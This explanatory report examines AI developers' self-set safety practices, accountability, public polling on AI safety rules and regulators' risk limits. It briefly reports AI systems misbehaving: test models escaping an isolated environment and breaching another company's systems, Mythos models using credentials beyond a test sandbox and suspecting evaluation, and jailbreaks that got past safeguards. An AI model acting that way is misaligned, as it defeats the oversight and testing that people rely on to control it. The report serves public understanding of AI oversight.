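# AI Developers' Safety Practices and the Standards the Public Expects

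## What are private safety practices, and what would make them accountable?

Private safety practices are the tests, safeguards, release rules and disclosures that a company adopts on its own authority to keep its products from doing harm. In AI, the phrase mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can write, answer questions, produce software and operate a computer. The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. They and their critics worry about models that help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and about models that act against their makers' intentions. Legislators have written few binding rules about these dangers, so developers largely write their own,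 check their own compliance and choose what to publish.

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had set that bar, run the tests and interpreted the results itself, and if it had judged them differently it could have released the model without anyone else's permission.

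An aircraft maker does need permission. *How it Works* (2026), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes seven phases between a proposed design and mass production. The maker supplies the engineering data, proposes how it will show that the design complies, and runs ground and flight tests. But the FAA sets the rules that apply to that particular aircraft (the "certification basis"), evaluates the test plans, inspects the prototypes, and decides whether to issue the type certificate that approves the design. Both industries test their own products, but they differ in who writes the rules and who makes the final decision.

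A June 2026 executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The White House's stated reason, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is that it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. There is also a technical reason for the lack of such requirements. OpenAI has said that it is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, but that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings unforeseen behaviour (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). In aviation, the FAA can write special conditions for an unusual design, and the maker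 must show that its new features are as safe as conventional ones. This approach depends on having accepted rules to compare against, and AI has far fewer of them.

The government can still intervene without a licensing requirement. In June 2026 it used a trade power in an emergency to impose export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already on the market. It acted after Amazon found what officials called a way round Fable's guardrails. The controls barred all use by foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, and the company switched both models off for its customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

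### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff and release to the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Other developers' processes differ in detail, but the work between training and release is similar enough to describe once. Outsiders can see more of some stages than others.

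Outsiders ordinarily see nothing of a model's training. This matters because a model can do damage before it is released. The public learned of this danger from an accident in the summer of 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

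Developers also test models internally, checking both what a model can do and what it tends to do. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and made most of them solvable only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Its outputs also included suspicions that it was being evaluated, more often than those of almost any earlier Claude model. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

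Developers invite a few outsiders to test models at this stage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a group called Frontier Design. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Everyone else has to wait for what the developers and evaluators publish.

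Developers also use filters to block dangerous requests, limit who may use which abilities, and monitor users. These safeguards can matter as much as the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same model with different restrictions. Safeguards also change late, so an outside test can go out of date within days. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for any request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, as Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). He did not claim that the model was dangerous, but complained that nobody outside could tell whether it was.

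AI developers make release decisions entirely in-house. At OpenAI, staff determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders learn the result, usually along with a system card, the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be long and candid, but the developer chooses what to include and how to interpret it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's card and agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's second biology threshold. The card showed the measurements rising, but he could not tell what score would have crossed the threshold.

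### What companies do, what they promise and what the public expects

Arguments about AI safety often confuse what companies do, what they promise and what the public expects. Companies' practices are often hidden, but their promises are on the record. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires the company to make or keep. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which dangers it tests for, what results it would consider dangerous and what it will do if it gets those results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one. Frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but some are now mandatory because California requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. The company still writes most of the content. The expected standard is the level of safety, and the kind of checking,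 that people say they want or that the law entitles them to.

These distinctions help explain a dispute between OpenAI and Apollo Research in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had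 misrepresented what was only the initial access, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right.

Meinke's complaint is about a promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to the standard itself, arguing that an independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) That objection would stand even if OpenAI gave Apollo everything Altman had offered, so pressing the company to keep its word would address only Meinke's complaint. A company that does more than the law requires, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, may still have promised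 too little, or promised it in terms that nobody can check.

Outside checks include both third-party evaluations and audits, which are different. In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests a model, as when the UK institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards. In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check a company's claims and procedures against a stated standard. Apollo's assignment is close to an audit. It must check four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that no model tried to do so during internal use. Neither of these two claims can be tested with access to only the finished product. If Apollo cannot see the relevant records, its work will fall short of an audit, even if the parties call it one.

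### Bovens's account of accountability

Almost everyone in these disputes favours accountability, which suggests that the word needs a clear definition. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, thought the term had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he proposed a narrow definition for the institutions of the European Union. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior.

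Under this definition, the obligation to give an account may be informal or even self-imposed. Bovens gives voluntary audits as an example, so a developer that invites auditors in can still meet the definition, but not if it remains free to offer any account it likes. Transparency alone is not enough either, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Anyone can read a system card, but nobody has the job of questioning it or the right to an answer from the developer.

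Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens argues that without the possibility of sanctions, the actor is merely supplying information, though the sanctions need not be used. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because some effective forums cannot punish. An ombudsman often cannot impose penalties but still wins redress, and an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. Bad publicity can also count as a consequence, as can a veto, which is what an aircraft maker faces.

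*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A conscientious, open company has the virtue, but the mechanism exists only if somebody can call the company to account when it would rather not be open. METR lists "accountability" as an element of all twelve frameworks it studied, but by this it means that the developers intend to set up internal and external oversight, which does not yet give them a relationship with a forum.

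For practical use the definition reduces to a test in three parts:

- Information: must the developer tell a particular outsider what it did, and answer that outsider's questions?
- Judgement: can the outsider reach its own verdict, against a standard that the developer did not write alone?
- Consequence: can a bad verdict lead to something that the developer does not control?

The condition about who wrote the standard goes further than Bovens, who asks only that the forum can judge. It belongs in the test because a forum can judge little if it can only apply the company's own standard. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, said in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) that the companies are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

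Aircraft certification passes on all three counts. The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 does well on judgement because the institute chose its own attacks and reached its own verdict. It falls short on information because the final safeguards went unchecked, and on consequence because OpenAI had no duty to act on the findings and risked little beyond embarrassment. The export controls of June 2026 imposed a consequence as heavy as any a developer has faced, but Anthropic had no published standard by which it could have known in advance what would trigger them.

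What would make these practices accountable also depends on whom the developer answers to. Under the June 2026 order, the government's criteria for choosing models for early review are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets them and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this arrangement. A developer could answer fully to the agency while the public learned neither what the agency asked nor what it decided.

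### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

- July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments, including security testing before release. A year later MIT Technology Review found better testing, but no meaningful transparency or accountability.
- September 2023. The first safety framework appeared.
- October 2023. President Biden ordered developers to test their models and report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts.
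- May 2024. At a summit in Seoul sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later.
- August 2025. The first duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect under the European Union's AI Act. California's law, known as SB 53, followed on 1 January 2026.
- May 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI, which brought every major American developer into voluntary government testing before release, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
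- June 2026. President Trump's executive order set up voluntary early access for the government, for up to 30 days. Officials finished the testing framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- 29 September 2026. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight that creates no new legal duties, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

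## What safety standards does the public expect?

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 86% of American adults support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% oppose it. The White House accord, which six companies had signed the day before, contains no binding rule of this kind. Respondents were not reacting to the accord, because Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before the signing. In 2025, Gallup similarly found that 97% of American adults want AI safety and security to be subject to rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

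Pollsters recruit respondents in different ways, which makes small differences between polls hard to interpret. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. It uses a probability-based panel, whose members are invited at random. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also used such a panel for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewing nearly the same people in early 2026 and again that summer. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed a standing panel run by the research organisation RAND and weighted the answers to match the adult population. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the polling company Verasight recruited some people at random and others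 through online targeting.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) relied on volunteers from online panels. Their opinions may differ from those of people who never sign up, and the stated margin of error does not account for this difference. The institute responds that YouGov, an established pollster, got closely matching results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023.

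The main questions and results were these:

| Survey | Fieldwork and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025, 2,000 US adults | How important is it that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI? | 78% gave 6 or more out of 10; 48% gave 10 |
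| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | 78% to 8% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Support or oppose: public disclosure of safety tests; independent review before deployment; federal power to block a system found to pose a risk | 89%, 89% and 80% support |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 US adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much, 22% about right |
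| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 US adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

### Who should write the rules, and who should check them

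In a Gallup survey that allowed more than one answer, 54% of respondents said the US government should write the safety rules, and 53% said companies should write a shared set together. Only 16% would let each company write its own, which is how developers produced most of their safety frameworks. For testing before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These shares add up to 157%, so many respondents wanted more than one tester. Most would not object to a developer testing its own models, provided that someone else tests them too.

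When polls ask people to choose between the government and AI companies on safety, more choose the government. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. In a Verasight poll, 49% said the government should have the final say when it and a company disagree about safety, 16% said the company should, and 35% were unsure.

Australians also want both government and industry involved. Researchers at Melbourne Business School, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*. Among Australian respondents, 80% wanted government oversight, 77% wanted government and industry to regulate together, and only 30% thought existing laws were adequate. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the survey literature in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*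 and noted that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain or the United States. Their review concentrates on North America and Europe, and they warn against extending its findings to other places.

Few people trust the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 3% of Americans trusted them a lot, 21% trusted them somewhat, 29% did not trust them much, and 45% did not trust them at all. The companies also get little credit for proposing regulation. In a Verasight survey, 43% thought the rules that AI companies have suggested for their own industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. A third said they did not know enough to judge.

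People trust the government more than the companies in these comparisons, but they don't trust it much. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, and that 31% approve of how President Trump is dealing with it. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, with options including governments, private firms, multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships. The most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers interpret this as declining to answer, but it could also mean that respondents distrusted every option. Among people who chose an institution or said that no oversight was necessary, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership.

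This distrust may help explain why independent experts poll so well. Respondents can imagine "independent experts" as people they trust, whereas a real tester is a named organization with a budget and political overseers. The AI Policy Institute found 71% support for mandatory safety testing before release but 59% for national-security testing by the federal government. The second proposal's narrower purpose may explain part of the drop, and naming the tester may explain another part.

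### As safe as flying

The most demanding expectation comes from the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), University of Queensland psychologist Noetel compares that standard with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial flying, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates.

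He uses a figure of about 150 aviation deaths a year, so a multiple of 4,000 implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI, which he compares to five Dreamliners crashing every day. This is the toll from catastrophes that may never occur, averaged over the rest of the century, not a count of current deaths.

Noetel's article mentions forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but does not set out the arithmetic. Those numbers match the results of the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that superforecasters' median estimates were 2.1%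 for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction, while AI experts' were 12% and 3%.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Suppose that extinction kills all 8 billion people alive, that a lesser catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of them, and that 75 years remain. Multiplying each toll by its probability then gives:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
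|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe | 1.72% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from a lesser catastrophe | 14 million | 72 million |
| Average expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 | 3,900 | 28,000 |

Both multiples are within a tenth of Noetel's, so he very probably calculated his this way or similarly. The match also reveals a slip in his article, where he describes the people behind the whole 2% to 12% range as having proven records in prediction tournaments. That is true of the superforecasters, but the 12% is the AI experts' figure.

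Noetel also quotes a risk of death of 1 in 30 million per flight. The multiple of 4,000 instead divides one yearly toll by another, and AI has no unit that corresponds to a flight. The two risks can still be compared per person. If 590,000 of 8 billion people die in an average year, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 13,600. A traveller would have to take about 2,200 flights a year, or six a day, to run the same risk in the air. So on these forecasts AI is 2,200 times more dangerous than flying for somebody who flies once a year, and 110 times more dangerous for somebody who flies twenty times. A comparison of worldwide tolls doesn't show this difference.

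The two tolls also rest on different kinds of evidence. Aviation's 150 is based on deaths that investigators counted, while more than two-thirds of the superforecasters' 590,000 comes from a 0.38% chance of extinction, which no record can confirm. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The multiple also changes sevenfold depending on which group of forecasters supplies the odds.

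Newer forecasts cover different events, so they do not replace the earlier ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. An event of that size could kill fewer people than aviation does in a year. Even so, the gap between the groups suggests that the public's demand for strict safety does not come from a belief that AI is more dangerous than experts think.

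A 2026 expert panel considered a wider range of harms, including financial losses and authoritarian takeover as well as deaths. It estimated that 5 of 24 categories of risk were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years, even with practical safeguards (University of Queensland, 2026). Commenting on the results, Neil Thompson of MIT said that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable. Because the panel did not consider only deaths, its estimates can't be converted into an equivalent number of plane crashes.

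These problems make the figure of 4,000 fragile, but it is hard to discount the forecasts enough to avoid the conclusion that AI falls far short of aviation's safety. At 150 deaths a year, aviation would kill 11,250 people over 75 years. The risk of extinction alone would cause more expected deaths than that unless its probability by 2100 were about 1 in 700,000 or lower. A probability of 1 in 10,000, far below any of the tournament's medians, would still make AI about 70 times as dangerous as commercial flying.

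The 94% is harder to interpret. People who hear "AI systems" may think of a chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic software, not of human extinction. Aviation's safety standards also include both a low death rate and a regulator's permission before an aircraft enters service. Noetel takes the answer to be about the death rate, but two other results from his survey don't fit that reading well. Half of the respondents would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Up to half might therefore accept it, and if "catastrophe" means what it meant in the tournament, a 1% risk is hundreds of times above the aviation level. And 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, but a 0.5% risk would still be far above the aviation level.

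### How much the polls can bear

Some of these polls come from people with a stake in the result. Noetel uses his survey to argue for mandatory testing and independent audits. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to strengthen America's position in technology. But pollsters with no obvious interest in stricter rules find majorities in the same direction. Fox News's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59% favored strict regulation and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. Sponsorship cannot explain the direction of opinion, though sponsors can greatly affect the size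 of a majority by choosing the answer options.

The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 78% chose mandatory standards and 8% chose no regulation, shows how wording can affect results. The "mandatory standards" option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people would choose the second option. To its credit, the institute tested eight framings of federal oversight and published the full range of support, from 59% to 78%.

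Leaving out a middle option can affect results even more. SafeAI's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), from an Australian campaign for AI safeguards, includes polling in which 69% of Australians chose strict regulation when there was no middle option. When they could choose a "balanced" option, 53% did so and 36% chose strict regulation. SARA also offered no middle option when it asked whether people feared too little regulation (74%) or too much (26%). Annenberg did allow "about the right amount", and 68% of Americans still said that the government had done too little. Majority support for more regulation than now exists therefore persists when people are offered a middle option, but majority support for strict regulation may not.

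Verasight's near-unanimous figures are also inflated by the way it asked its questions. On disclosure, it offered four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and no option for people who were unsure. Another question, which did have such an option, asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe. On that question, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Many of the 89% who support disclosure had probably not considered the idea before and agreed because it sounded sensible.

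People who have thought little about a policy may change their minds when it becomes controversial. Annenberg found that opposition to new local data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys in 2026. But the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. Shaw, one of the pollsters for Fox News, was more cautious in June, saying that attitudes to AI's efficacy and regulation "remain fluid", according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026).

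Several pollsters tried to include the downside of safety measures by adding a phrase such as "even if it slows down AI development". Most respondents would hardly see this as a drawback, because 64% of Americans already think AI is developing too fast. A harder question would name something people might lose because of the delay, such as a medical treatment or a job. SARA came closest by offering longer lives and a solved climate problem, and support for caution there fell to about half.

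Many Americans care about falling behind China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. It adds that the results don't show how people rank safety against that competition. Gallup similarly found that 80% favor keeping safety rules and 79% think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

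AP-NORC's survey, conducted the same week as Quinnipiac's, asked respondents to rate several goals on one scale. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly. These ratings suggest that more people put safety first, but they don't show whether people would give up one goal for the other. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask whether people would still want a safety rule if it let China take the lead.

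### Which expectations survive a change of wording

Independent testing has the firmest support. Majorities backed it when Gallup let people choose several testers, when Verasight asked a yes-or-no question, and when the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between required and voluntary government review (65% to 22%). When pollsters asked people to support or oppose a single proposal for outside testing or review, the lowest support was 59%, with 23% opposed, for national-security testing by the federal government. Support is weaker among young people, with half of voters under 35 preferring required review to voluntary review. It is less clear what people mean by "independent", because these questions don't specify who pays the tester or whether it sees internal records, which OpenAI and Apollo Research disagreed about.

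Disclosure is nearly as popular, though pollsters have done less to test that support against counterarguments. In addition to Verasight's 89%, Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 76% of Americans thought companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. But Verasight gave respondents no reason for keeping test results secret, such as the danger of helping attackers, so support might fall if they heard one.

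The public consistently favours a power to block a release, but the level of support varies with the question. The 80% who back it were asked about a system "found to pose a risk", which assumes that somebody has already settled whether the system is dangerous. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, support for the government fell to 49%, still three times the share for companies. Most people want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous model, but fewer are sure that it should be the federal government. Together with testing and disclosure, such a power would give the public the information, judgement and consequences that accountability requires.

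Support for a ban depends largely on the alternative offered. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Most of the 63% probably wanted rules, which that question did not offer, so the figure is weak evidence of a mandate for prohibition. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

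Opinion is also unsettled on which level of government should act. Annenberg found that 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. In an AI Policy Institute poll, half of voters said they would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, and only 16% would bar them from regulating.

The public's expectations are least settled on how much risk is acceptable. The same Australians who want AI to be as safe as aviation are split about evenly on whether to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe if the benefits are large enough. A regulator that wanted to enforce the public's limit would not find a usable number in these surveys.

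## Who should decide how safe is safe enough?

Until the 1980s, regulators of nuclear power and heavy industry also lacked a usable figure for the risk people would accept. That decade they published limits on the yearly chance that an accident would kill somebody. They drew on the risks people already ran and what people said they wanted, but officials and ministers made the final choice and had to defend it in public.

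### What people put up with and what they ask for

In 1969, the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr looked for the answer in accident statistics. He argued that society had had decades to weigh the dangers of its technologies against their benefits, so existing death rates showed roughly how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Economists call such evidence a revealed preference, because people show what they want by what they do. Starr estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt power station, and he used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear power.

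He also compared dangers that people choose with dangers that others impose on them. For each activity he calculated deaths per person per hour of exposure and set them against the average yearly benefit. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones, according to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*

But people may put up with a danger only because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues therefore asked people directly, a method that yields expressed preferences. In their 1978 study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable from each. They generally thought existing risks were too high, which is hard to explain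 if they had accepted those risks in return for the benefits. They also saw little connection between how risky something was and how much good it did, but they were willing to accept more risk from things that did more good. On this evidence, Starr was right that people trade safety for benefits, but he could not work out from current death rates how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. A survey of 76 members of one organisation can't settle that for a country either, and respondents could ask for more safety without having to give anything up for it.

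Starr's method would not work well for AI. There are no statistics on AI catastrophes, and using a chatbot does not mean agreeing to a danger that falls equally on people who never use one. By his own analysis, such an involuntary risk should meet the stricter standard.

### How regulators chose their limits

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to define that standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that regulators had no method for calculating a reactor's risk until 1975, so they approved plants without stating how much danger remained. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, to spell out its safety objectives.

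A committee of expert advisers proposed trial numbers for nuclear safety goals in 1980. The NRC then held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment, and tried out a revised version for two years before adopting its final goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The NRC set the same ratio for cancer deaths. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. The goals help the NRC judge its own regulations, and a plant cannot get a licence merely by meeting them.

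Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, concluded in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" and that people had too little information to form one. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a plain account for general readers. It distinguishes acceptable risks, which people will take more or less as they are, from tolerable risks, which people will live with for some benefit if somebody controls them properly and keeps trying to reduce them.

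This distinction supports the British rule that operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, an operator in the lowest band may rely on up-to-date codes and good practice, but one in the middle band must demonstrate that it has met this standard in its particular case.

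These bands concern individual risk, the yearly probability that a particular person will die from the hazard. Societal risk is the probability of a single event that kills many people. HSE's limit for a major industrial site is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

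A plant can meet the individual limit and still exceed the societal one. Suppose 5,000 people live beside a chemical plant, and an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 would kill 50 of them. Each resident's risk of dying in it is 1 in 200,000 a year, which is twenty times lower than the individual limit, but the plant exceeds the societal limit.

Something similar happens with the forecasts behind the comparison between AI and flying. Spreading the tournament's odds evenly over 75 years gives these yearly figures:

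| | British limit | Superforecasters on AI | AI experts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 13,600 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Chance of a mass-fatality event | 1 in 5,000, for 50 or more deaths | 1 in 3,600, for over 800 million deaths | 1 in 625, for over 800 million deaths |

On the superforecasters' odds, the risk from AI falls just within the individual limit, so it would be tolerable under HSE's approach if developers did everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. It exceeds the societal limit, although that limit is for an accident that kills 50 people. On the experts' odds, the risk exceeds both limits. HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says that the societal one applies directly only to major industrial installations, so the table is not a ruling on AI. But whoever chooses the measure largely determines the verdict, and better forecasts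 cannot settle which measure to use.

Public opinion can also outweigh low death rates in decisions about safety rules. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, British regulators consulted the public on licensing adventure centres. Past death rates were low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for activities such as making explosives or running nuclear sites. The public still wanted licences, and the rules came into force in 1996.

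### Khlaaf and West on who sets the limit for AI

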